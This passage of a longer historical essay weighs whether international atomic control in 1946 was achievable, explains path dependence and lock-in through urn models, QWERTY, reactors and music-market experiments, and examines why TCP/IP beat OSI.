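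Secretary of State James Byrnes had already tried a milder offer. In December 1945 he took to Moscow a plan that let one stage begin before the previous one was complete and left out key passages on the stages. Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put the passages back. The Soviet government agreed to create the UN commission, but Holloway says the two sides did not discuss the substance of control. The episode suggests that any milder offer in June 1946 might also have been reversed, because Truman and the Senate would have wanted the safeguards restored before ratifying a treaty.

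### A different American negotiator

Truman could easily have chosen someone other than Baruch, and he soon regretted his choice. But he had chosen Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Another candidate they trusted would probably have shared many of Baruch's views, and one without their trust would have had more trouble getting a treaty through the Senate.

Any negotiator would also have worked for a government that saw little need to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one or two decades to build a bomb. Williams quotes Baruch as saying, "After all, we've got it and they haven't". Some scientists were just as confident. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the physicist Arthur Compton told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviet bomb was at least four years away and that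 he would not be surprised if it took until 1970.

Having Roosevelt still in office might not have helped either. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, who think that Truman was at first more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life.

A better negotiator could at least have asked Soviet leaders in private what they would accept. Holloway finds no substantive discussion of the bomb between the American and Soviet governments from the bombing of Hiroshima until the UN talks opened. Oppenheimer, the physicist who wrote most of the consultants' report, later criticised Washington for relying on the United Nations instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Private talks might have avoided the public quarrel over the veto, but they would have produced international control only if Stalin had wanted it.

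### A Soviet acceptance

Stalin decided Soviet atomic policy largely by himself, so no minutes of a committee debate show how close he came to accepting. Some of the best evidence comes from his cables in late 1946, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested endorsing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later.

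The cables show that Stalin could change his public position quickly. However, Molotov was responding to American criticism, and he placed the inspectors within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin's care over such wording does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

Stalin's actions suggest that he did not want international control. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb programme, to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated the west of the country. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Inspection would have been especially dangerous for him in 1946, because the programme was short of uranium and had no working reactor until December. The Americans would have learned how far behind the programme was and which sites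 to attack. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

Even if Stalin had accepted, American commitment would have been in doubt. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The stages would have let the administration learn about Soviet resources early and then withdraw before giving up any bombs.

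The historian Vladislav Zubok suggests that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe include this among their "most distant counterfactuals", but it requires only a fairly small change to history, since a man in his sixties can die without any change to politics or institutions. It is less certain what his successors would have done. Lavrentiy Beria, one of the most powerful likely successors, was already in charge of the bomb programme. After Stalin died in March 1953, the new leaders tested a hydrogen bomb that August, although by then it was much harder to turn back.

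### Where historians disagree

Historians who see a missed opportunity emphasise what Washington failed to try. Bundy found a pattern of evasion after September 1945, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged Truman to approach Moscow directly. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Chace's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) goes further, suggesting that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded. But Acheson needed Soviet consent to succeed, and Chace's counterfactual assumes that consent, which is the part that most needs an argument.

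Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blamed both governments because neither would take the risks the other required for an agreement. Craig and Radchenko emphasise Stalin's commitment to the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. In their view, any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal threat to Moscow, and any sequence of steps towards international control would have favoured one side. American leaders also wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have been enough.

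Most of these obstacles had the same cause, the rivalry between the two countries. A better draft or a different envoy would have left that rivalry in place, so the effort would probably still have failed. If the two governments had trusted each other, most of the obstacles would have disappeared together, but no single decision in 1946 could have created that trust.

The historians disagree partly because they had access to different records. Bernstein and Bundy wrote before the main Soviet documents became available, so they could describe American evasions in much more detail than Soviet aims. Holloway had interviews with Soviet scientists and, later, archival documents. The Soviet evidence counts heavily against the possibility of full international control. Stalin's decree came almost ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's changes cannot have caused the crash programme.

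That evidence is weaker against a more modest bargain, one that let the Soviet Union build bombs but limited how many each side could have. Bundy pointed out that Washington never seriously considered this. The decree shows that Stalin wanted a bomb, and such a treaty would have let him have one. It was never offered, so nobody knows how he would have replied.

### An estimate for one chain

Even if Truman had offered the Acheson–Lilienthal plan unchanged in June 1946, lasting international control would have required four more steps. The probabilities below are rough estimates, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

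| Step | Estimated chance | Chance of the whole chain if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin accepts foreign ownership and inspection | 5% | 6% |
| The two governments agree on the stages | 40% | 0.75% |
| The US Senate ratifies the treaty | 50% | 0.6% |
| The agreement lasts ten years | 30% | 1% |
| **All four** | **0.3%** | |

The result depends most on Stalin's acceptance. Making that step certain would multiply the chance of success by twenty, while making any other step certain would leave it at 1 per cent or less. Even raising the estimate for Stalin from 5 to 20 per cent would give the whole chain only a 1.2 per cent chance.

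By the same figures, Baruch's changes probably made little difference. If they reduced the chance that Stalin would accept from 5 to 2 per cent, the chance of lasting control fell from 0.3 to about 0.1 per cent.

In the late 1940s some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to use the threat of war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control before it built its own bomb. But the American public was weary of war, the armed forces had demobilised, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. American planners also had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. A threat was therefore unlikely to produce international control, and might have started a war instead.

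### Weaker results than full control

The first Soviet test could more easily have come earlier or later than not at all. In 1945 Soviet scientists searching Germany found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first, experimental reactor. He originally aimed to have a bomb in 1947, and a later reactor, which made plutonium, was shut down for a year by technical problems. Intelligence also sped up the work, since the first Soviet bomb followed the American design. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

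A little less luck or information could therefore have delayed the first Soviet atomic test into the 1950s. A later test might also have delayed the hydrogen bomb, because the 1949 test prompted the United States to develop one. But the delay would have depended on events in mines and laboratories, not on what Baruch said in his speech. It would probably have lasted only a few years, since Stalin had committed so many people to the programme and Soviet prospectors eventually found enough uranium.

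Some international inspection began despite the failure of 1946. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957 with the Soviet Union as a member. The agency inspects nuclear materials, whereas the Authority would have owned the world's supply. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was more common than Lilienthal's consultants had believed, so the Authority would have struggled to keep its monopoly even if both governments had accepted it.

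The hydrogen bomb is a better candidate for a missed opportunity. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested that the United States ask other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and that it build the weapon only if that effort failed. Bundy argued in The New York Review of Books that this may have been a great chance for workable arms control. Neither the American nor the Soviet government raised the idea with the other. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

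Fermi and Rabi's proposal avoided the main obstacles of 1946. Truman could have tried it without giving up any weapon he already had, and the Soviet Union could also have kept its atomic bombs. Neither country would have had to admit foreign inspectors, because the two physicists expected that instruments outside a country could probably detect a test. Stalin might still have refused, or accepted while continuing research in secret. But the proposal would have required much less of him than the Baruch Plan, so his refusal of that plan in 1946 is weak evidence of how he would have answered in 1949.

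## Path dependence and lock-in

Stalin was so set on having an atomic bomb that a different American offer in 1946 would probably have changed little. Other outcomes have depended on much smaller events. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers the left or the right. At first people use both sides of the road. Then slightly more drivers end up on one side, perhaps because a dog ran in front of one of them, and joining the majority becomes safer. Soon everyone drives on that side, and a small reward would not persuade anyone to switch, since a driver who switched alone would face oncoming traffic.

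This is path dependence, in which early events change which later outcomes are likely. The island ends in lock-in, in which leaving a path has become too difficult or expensive for those on it, even if another path would be better. Because of path dependence, the answer to the second question can be yes even for a very small decision, and lock-in can make the difference last.

### The Pólya urn

The standard model, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. A second red raises the chance to 3/4, while a black returns it to 1/2.

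The chance of three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, twice what it would be with a fair coin. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with a chance of 1/12, so the total chance is also 1/4. After three draws, then, zero, one, two and three reds are all equally likely. Likewise, when the urn holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely.

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. The share of red can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and the early draws have the most influence on where. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. Once the urn holds fifty of each colour, drawing a red ball raises that chance only from 50 to 54 per cent, and the share of red will very probably end within ten percentage points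 of where it stands.

If each ball drawn from an urn is put back with another of the opposite colour, rather than the same colour, each draw still affects the next. But the colour in the minority is always more likely to be added, so the urn tends towards half and half. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) therefore distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run result. Gold rushes and trappers' routes influenced which parts of the American West were settled first, but Page doubts that they decided whether settlers would reach California at all. Similarly, a historian may show that a decision changed the following year's events without showing that it changed the long-run result.

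### Two competing technologies

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied similar reasoning to people choosing between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses permanently. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

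If *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> people have already chosen A and B, an R-agent gets *a* + *rn*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b* + *rn*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *a* is larger than *b* and *r* is the value each earlier adopter adds. An R-agent will choose B once B's lead, *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. S-agents will switch to A once A's lead passes a similar threshold.

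Suppose that everyone values their preferred technology 4.5 more than the alternative, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. While neither technology leads by more than four adopters, people follow their own tastes, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by five, even people who prefer B do better with A, and so does everyone who arrives later. One technology is bound to reach a lead of five, on average after 25 adopters. The first adopter shifts the odds from 50:50 to 60:40 in favour of the technology they choose, and a lead of three makes the odds 80:20.

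The order in which people arrive can decide which technology wins. If five R-agents come first and five S-agents follow, all ten choose A. If the same ten people alternate, five choose each technology and either could still win. Arthur defines "small events" as whatever the observer does not know, which here is the order of arrival. Someone who knew the full order could predict the winner, so the model, like Bouterse's account of contingency, does not require real randomness.

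Lock-in also gets harder to undo as A's lead grows. A payment of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next S-agent to choose B when A leads by five, but the payment would have to exceed 100.5 when A leads by 105. Under diminishing returns, a technology would instead lose appeal as it spread, as hydroelectric power does when companies use up the best dam sites. The two technologies would then share the market, and the order in which agents arrived would stop mattering.

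### What keeps people on a path

Increasing returns have several sources. One is the network effect, in which a product or technique is worth more to each user when others use it too. EH.Net's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. Protocols such as TCP/IP and OSI also have this property. Another source is learning, since engineers improve a design by watching it in use. Past investment also holds people to a path. A factory will keep an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one.

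Expectations can lock in a choice before anyone has invested much, because people choose what they think others will choose. The economic historian Paul David, in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), adds that organisations rely on shared codes and channels of information, which resemble durable machinery. One department gains little from adopting a new code if the others keep the old one.

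Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. Citizens cannot easily switch to another set of laws the way customers can leave a firm with a poor product. People who gain from a policy organise to defend it, and those in power can change the rules to stay in power. Drafters often deliberately make constitutions hard to amend. Reform can also hurt a politician now, while its benefits may arrive only after that politician has left office.

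American health insurance illustrates how vested interests grow. In Page's summary of work by the political scientist Jacob Hacker, Roosevelt won public pensions in the 1930s but not national health care. During the Second World War, the government limited wages for reasons unrelated to health care. It did not limit benefits, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance. Unions and employees came to expect it, and the health-care system came to cater to firms.

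Legal precedent is another source of path dependence. Judges give weight to earlier rulings, so the first court to decide a question influences many later cases. Because later judges sometimes overturn precedents, the first ruling makes some outcomes more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

### Early events, whole paths and increasing returns

The order of draws doesn't affect the final contents of a Pólya urn. Two reds followed by a black leave the same balls as a black followed by two reds. Page calls this "phat dependence", rearranging the letters of "path". Order does matter if later draws count for more. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black, and the first draw adds one ball of the color drawn, the second two and the third four. Red, red, black then leaves four red balls and five black, while black, red, red leaves seven red and two black.

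Sometimes only early events affect the outcome. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is put back without adding any others. Once the same colour has come up three times in a row, the other ball is removed, so every later draw gives the same colour. A historian who claims this kind of early dependence has to find the point after which later events stopped affecting the outcome. To claim that the whole path mattered, the historian has to show that the same events in a different order would have produced a different outcome, which is usually much harder.

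Page shows that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for path dependence, though many writers treat them as proof of it. Around 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars all benefited from increasing returns, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, most Americans lived in the countryside, and the electricity supply barely extended beyond the cities. Page thinks petrol would have won in almost every rerun of history.

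Page shows that path dependence does not require increasing returns by imagining an urn with one red, one maroon, one green and one brown ball. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Each draw makes the drawn colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. Yet somebody who could not tell red from maroon, or green from brown, would see an ordinary Pólya urn. Two institutions that each create demand for the other could keep a country on a path in this way.

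Page argues that path dependence usually arises because an early choice rules out other options. If everyone had the money and patience for two kinds of typewriter, the popularity of one would not stop them from buying the other. Governments have limited budgets, land and political capital, so a programme that uses them up can shape later policy even if it does not become more attractive as it grows.

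A mathematical theorem makes it difficult to claim that history matters forever. If a process has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and can get from any state to any other by some route, however unlikely, then its long-run pattern is the same wherever it starts. A claim that a decision had a permanent effect therefore implies that at least one of these conditions fails. A claim that the effect lasted for decades is easier to defend, because the starting point may influence a process for a very long time even when all the conditions hold.

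### The QWERTY keyboard

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. QWERTY machines were ahead when people began learning to touch-type. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had those machines, and offices bought them because typists knew QWERTY. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David repeated a claim from US Navy experiments that the cost of retraining typists on it would be recovered within ten days, but hardly anyone switched. He concluded that the market had settled too early on "the wrong system".

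Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that David's story combines claims of very different strength. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats.

| Degree | What it claims | A version for videotape |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice affects later ones, but nobody is worse off for it | VHS and Beta were equally good, and VHS happened to win |
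| Second | The path turned out worse than another, but nobody could have known this when choosing | Beta proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | A better option was known and feasible, and people did not take it | Most buyers preferred Beta, but each was unaware that the others did |

Third-degree path dependence requires that people could have known, then or now, that another option was better. It is not enough that someone can identify a better option in hindsight. There must also have been a workable way to switch that cost less than it gained, including the cost of getting everyone to move together. If switching would have cost more than it was worth, staying put was not a mistake.

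If the ten-day claim were true, it would meet this standard, but any large employer could then have retrained its own typists at a profit without waiting for anyone else. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis also questioned the evidence. Dvorak himself seems to have been involved in the Navy's study. In a 1956 experiment for the US General Services Administration, typists retrained on Dvorak needed more than 25 days of practice just to regain their old speed. Typists given extra training on QWERTY then improved more than the Dvorak group did. QWERTY's survival may well be path dependent, but there is little reason to think the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard.

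The history of videotape suggests that an early lead is not always decisive. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS cassette was larger and held more tape. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

Liebowitz and Margolis have a more general objection to Arthur. In one of his examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B's returns grow faster. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that if each technology had an owner who expected 100 adopters, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early users, and B's owner up to 2,090. B should therefore win despite its poor start.

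This argument works well for products that have owners, such as video recorders. Arthur's model, however, assumes technologies that are open to all, and nobody can buy up a traffic rule or a constitution and profit from replacing it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report that claims of inferior lock-in in private markets lack empirical support, but acknowledge that less is known about lock-in outside markets. Pierson's mechanisms operate mostly outside markets.

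David answered the critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, where he treats path dependence as a property of how a process unfolds, which need not involve inefficiency. He is right about whether an outcome could have been different, since the victory of VHS could have been contingent even if VHS was no worse than Beta. Efficiency still matters for judging how much depended on the choice, because if the formats were equally good, a different winner would have changed little.

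### Light-water reactors

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes a case in which governments made many of the choices. Most nuclear power stations use ordinary ("light") water as both coolant and moderator. Cowan reports that light-water reactors are considered inferior to other designs, such as those using heavy water or gas and graphite, and attributes their dominance largely to the US Navy, which developed them for submarines.

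The Navy's Hyman Rickover chose light-water reactors before all the studies of the alternatives were complete. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, which made the naval reactors, then offered power companies complete stations at a fixed price and bore any extra costs. American subsidies in Europe covered only reactor types that had been tested in the United States.

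Learning and expectations completed the lock-in of light-water reactors. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 per cent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 per cent. Buyers also ordered reactors much larger than any with an operating record. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926.

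The Navy probably had less freedom to choose a different reactor than Rickover's haste suggests. It put a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, and replaced it with a water-cooled one after less than two years at sea. The decision to use water-cooled reactors in civilian power stations seems more likely to have been open. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted more research before work began on Shippingport, the first large American nuclear power station, but did not get its way. A delay would have given other designs time to catch up, and in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. The difference would probably have lasted, since light water still led among the reactors under construction decades later.

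The adoption of light-water reactors does not qualify as third-degree path dependence, because even if it was a mistake, nobody could have been confident of that at the time. Studies from the early 1950s estimated that electricity would cost least from a light-water design, at 6.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, and most from a sodium-graphite design, at 10.3. The engineer who summarised them warned that even this gap might be within the margin of uncertainty. The Navy's programme was also not a small event in Arthur's sense, so the case is better evidence of what a large early customer can do than of the power of accidents.

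### The same market, run several times

Historians of keyboards and reactors have only one history to study. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this limitation by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to and rate 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

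Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the researchers used this group's downloads as the measure of a song's quality. They randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a random grid. In the second, participants in these worlds saw them in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

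In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so ordinary sampling differences do not explain this variation. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Nobody could have predicted exactly which songs would succeed, however much they knew about the songs or the listeners, because the songs were identical in every world and the listeners were similar.

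The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a 2007 article for The New York Times Magazine, Watts wrote that the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of the 48 for quality, came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertisers and critics add to it and people can talk to one another. But in their experiment, downloading one song did not prevent anyone from downloading another, and people could change their minds without retraining or rebuilding anything. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of seeing what others chose and omits most of what makes a technical standard or a law hard to abandon.

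In a second study, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested how long the effects of a false ranking last. The experiment had 12,207 participants, some of whom saw the popularity ranking upside down, with the least popular songs presented as hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs gradually recovered.

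## Why the Internet runs on TCP/IP and not on OSI

In the music experiments, researchers could estimate how good a song was from the choices of people who couldn't see what others had chosen. Network protocols can't be tested this way, because a protocol is useful only if other people use it too. That makes it hard to tell whether TCP/IP beat OSI because it was better or because more people already used it.

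### What the two sets of protocols did

In the 1970s IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and Honeywell each sold networks that could not communicate with the other companies' networks. TCP/IP and OSI were rival solutions to this problem. Both relied on packet switching, in which one computer splits a message into small packets and another puts them back together.

TCP/IP takes its name from its two main protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries each packet from one network to the next until it reaches its destination. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at either end, puts the packets in order and resends any that go missing. Protocols for e-mail, file transfer and other uses work on top of these two. OSI's designers were more ambitious, dividing networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications at the top, and planning standards for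 all of them.

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell 2013) traces the rivalry to a dispute about how packets should travel. The French engineer Louis Pouzin wanted each packet to travel independently, with no connection set up in advance. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred "virtual circuits", which imitate a telephone call. In 1975 an international group of researchers proposed a protocol that worked Pouzin's way to the CCITT, the international body for telephone and telegraph standards, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's first chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed a small community of contractors in developing TCP/IP. Many of the group's other researchers joined the OSI project, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in 1977 at the request of the British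 computer industry.

By the mid-1980s OSI had far more supporters than TCP/IP. IBM, DEC, Honeywell and General Motors backed it, as did the European Economic Community and governments in Europe, North America and Asia. TCP/IP depended mainly on ARPA and, later, on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities.

### The decisions in order

| Date | Decision | Side it favoured |
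|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The US Defense Department requires TCP/IP on its packet networks | TCP/IP |
| January 1983 | ARPA stops supporting the old protocol of its own network, the ARPANET | TCP/IP |
| By 1983 | Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system includes TCP/IP | TCP/IP |
| February 1985 | An expert committee advises the Defense Department to move gradually to OSI | OSI |
| 1985 | NSF requires TCP/IP at universities whose Internet connections it funds | TCP/IP |
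| 1988 | The US Commerce Department tells federal agencies to buy OSI products | OSI |
| 1994 | European governments and a US federal panel abandon OSI-only policies | Neither |

The ARPANET's old protocol, NCP, could not send messages to other networks. Jon Postel, who edited the Internet's technical documents, published the plan to replace it with TCP/IP, *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (1981), fourteen months before the deadline. Computers that had not converted by then could communicate only through makeshift arrangements.

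Many universities ran Berkeley Unix, and ARPA had helped pay to add TCP/IP to it, so a department that bought a Unix computer got the protocols at no extra cost. NSF's 1985 rule then gave universities a reason to turn them on.

The National Research Council advised the Defense Department in *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985), which compared TCP with TP-4, the OSI protocol that did the same job and that OSI's designers had partly derived from TCP. The report found the two functionally equivalent, with neither "intrinsically superior". The department already had a policy of using outside standards that met military needs. Postel (1985) reproduces a letter in which Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, asked for a transition strategy and for test facilities to be ready when companies began selling TP-4.

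The Commerce Department's rule, known as GOSIP, became compulsory for new purchases in August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*. One of its aims, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was "to stimulate the development of commercial products" that followed OSI. Four years later, a panel of federal officials concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). The panel advised agencies to choose protocols based on their own needs, costs and existing equipment. After that, agencies no longer had to buy OSI products.

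### Did buyers choose the better protocols?

Maathuis and Smit (2003), in *The Battle Between Standards*, asked whether TCP/IP's victory was a case of third-degree path dependence, in which people pass up a better option they know about and could adopt. Using a method from Liebowitz and Margolis, they collected what experts wrote at the time about the two sets of protocols, mostly in the trade magazine *Data Communications*, and compared these judgments with figures on which protocols people used.

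The market figures are incomplete. On the networks of multinational companies, TCP/IP products carried 15 per cent of the traffic in 1989 and an estimated 18 per cent in 1991, while OSI products carried 2 and 4 per cent. The number of countries using OSI rose from 25 to 31 between April 1992 and January 1993 and then stopped growing, while the number connected to the Internet kept rising quickly.

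Experts complained most about OSI's complexity. Its committees could not agree on one transport protocol, so they adopted five. According to a 1987 article, fully checking whether a product followed the transport standard would take 100 million tests. Some companies left out parts of a standard to save money, and their products worked badly with those of other companies. ISO also charged for copies of its standards, while TCP/IP's documents cost pennies a page.

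OSI was better than TCP/IP in some ways. One expert wrote in 1988 that TCP/IP's programs for e-mail, file transfer and remote login were years behind OSI's. Another said that OSI's file-transfer protocol could do significantly more than TCP/IP's. A federal panel reported in 1994 that the Internet was "highly vulnerable" to attack and that its main routing protocols were largely unprotected, whereas companies were starting to sell OSI products with security features. The Internet was also running out of addresses, because IP's 32 binary digits per address allow only about 4.3 billion and the system for allocating them wasted many.

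Maathuis and Smit concluded that TCP/IP rated better than OSI in many respects when buyers had to choose, so there was no third-degree path dependence. At most there was first-degree path dependence, in which buyers knowingly accepted drawbacks such as weak security. They did not rule out lock-in, and argued only that it had caused no avoidable harm.

The magazine articles appeared in 1987 or later, after the ARPANET, Berkeley and NSF had adopted TCP/IP, so their ratings are limited evidence of why those three chose it. The National Research Council's expert review, the closest in time to those decisions, found the main protocols equivalent. TCP/IP's clear advantage in the later ratings therefore seems to have come less from the design of TCP itself than from what people had built with it.

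Maathuis and Smit acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect popularity rather than quality. Liebowitz and Margolis call one standard better than another only if it would be worth more to every user when both had the same market share. Suppose that each percentage point of share adds *r* to a protocol's value. In 1989 TCP/IP had 15 per cent of the traffic and OSI had 2 per cent, so TCP/IP's share gave it an advantage of 13*r*. A reviewer who compared the protocols at their actual shares would have preferred TCP/IP even if OSI would have been worth 12*r* more at equal shares.

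Several of the advantages that Maathuis and Smit list for TCP/IP came from its earlier use. Many engineers knew it, companies sold working products, and it had been shown to work in operation. The free software also came from earlier decisions, since ARPA had paid for much of it. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was "much more complete" but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and ready to load. That was a sensible reason for a company to choose TCP/IP, but a different funding decision a decade earlier could have made it just as sensible to choose something else.

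Money cannot explain everything, however, because OSI had plenty of it. In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015), a computer scientist who sat on the National Research Council's committee, estimates that the contest wasted billions of dollars outside the United States. He blames OSI's design by committee and credits the Internet's engineers with constantly testing working code. Crocker (2013), who managed teams that built commercial software for both sets of protocols, gives a similar explanation in *OSI*. In his view, OSI's engineers tried to satisfy every requirement on everyone's list, while the Internet's engineers looked for the requirements that all the lists shared, delivered those quickly and added to them later.

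Landweber and Crocker both worked on the TCP/IP side, but Russell, who is more sympathetic to OSI, also describes a process that was bound to be slow. Anyone with an interest could take part, including IBM and the telephone companies, which had businesses to protect. Computer engineers and telephone engineers never settled their dispute over virtual circuits, so the standards included designs with and without them. These problems had little to do with ARPA's spending. Without its subsidies, TCP/IP would have been weaker, but OSI would probably still have been late.

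### Would some common protocol have prevailed?

In *The History of the Internet*, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2013) found that the ARPANET was only one of many networks, and not a particularly large one. They argue that the others would probably have joined up even without it. In *Competing Histories of Technology*, Leslie (2013) disputes accounts of inevitable progress, arguing that the Internet's growth depended on cooperation among researchers in several countries.

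Leslie's evidence fits the first view better than it might seem. It includes packet-switching work by Donald Davies in Britain, Pouzin's network in France and a commercial network designed independently in Spain. A single decision could not easily have stopped so many groups. Companies also wanted computers that could communicate with one another. General Motors had dozens of factories and hundreds of suppliers whose computers could not.

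It is less certain that everyone would have used the same protocol. Jack Haverty, who designed networks at the software company Oracle in the early 1990s, built a product that passed data between networks running different protocols. Cisco's routers, which direct traffic between networks, could handle about twenty protocols. The world could have kept several protocols and relied on translation between them.

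But translating between protocols was a nuisance. Nowicki (2025), in *Why did TCP win?*, recalls refusing to support several protocols in 1989 because testing every combination was too hard. Haverty found that many of his customers with mixed networks had already decided to move to TCP. By the 1980s, it was therefore close to certain that networks would be joined somehow, and likely that one protocol would dominate. Even DEC, whose own DECnet was popular, moved DECnet to OSI's protocols in 1987, according to the Computer History Museum.

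### Did it have to be TCP/IP?

In February 2025 Haverty asked other veterans on a history mailing list why TCP had won. Brian Carpenter, once an advocate of OSI, replied that TCP worked, came with a full set of applications and was free on Unix. He added in *Why did TCP win?* (Carpenter, 2025) that publicity for OSI had prepared buyers for a protocol that no company owned, but that TCP/IP was ready first. Crocker (2025) agreed that free software mattered but doubted that Unix did, because few buyers used it. Bradner (2025) listed ten causes, including the CCITT's refusal in the 1970s and NSF's decision to allow only TCP/IP on its network.

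Chiappa (2025) emphasised the number of people already connected, and suggested a way to test how much that number mattered. For a short time, many organisations had internal networks with no outside connection, so they could use any protocol. Novell's NetWare, a rival product for networks of personal computers, was very successful among them. This suggests that much of TCP/IP's appeal came from the Internet it gave access to. The test is imperfect, because NetWare was designed for small office networks and TCP/IP for joining large ones.

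The participants also disagree about when the outcome was settled. Crocker says TCP/IP had clearly won by the late 1980s. Partridge (2025) thinks that in 1988 DECnet could easily have become dominant, and OSI could have with great luck, but that by 1991 only a serious failure to solve the addressing problem could have stopped TCP/IP. Attendance at meetings of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the Internet's main standards group, rose from 82 to 372 between 1988 and 1991.

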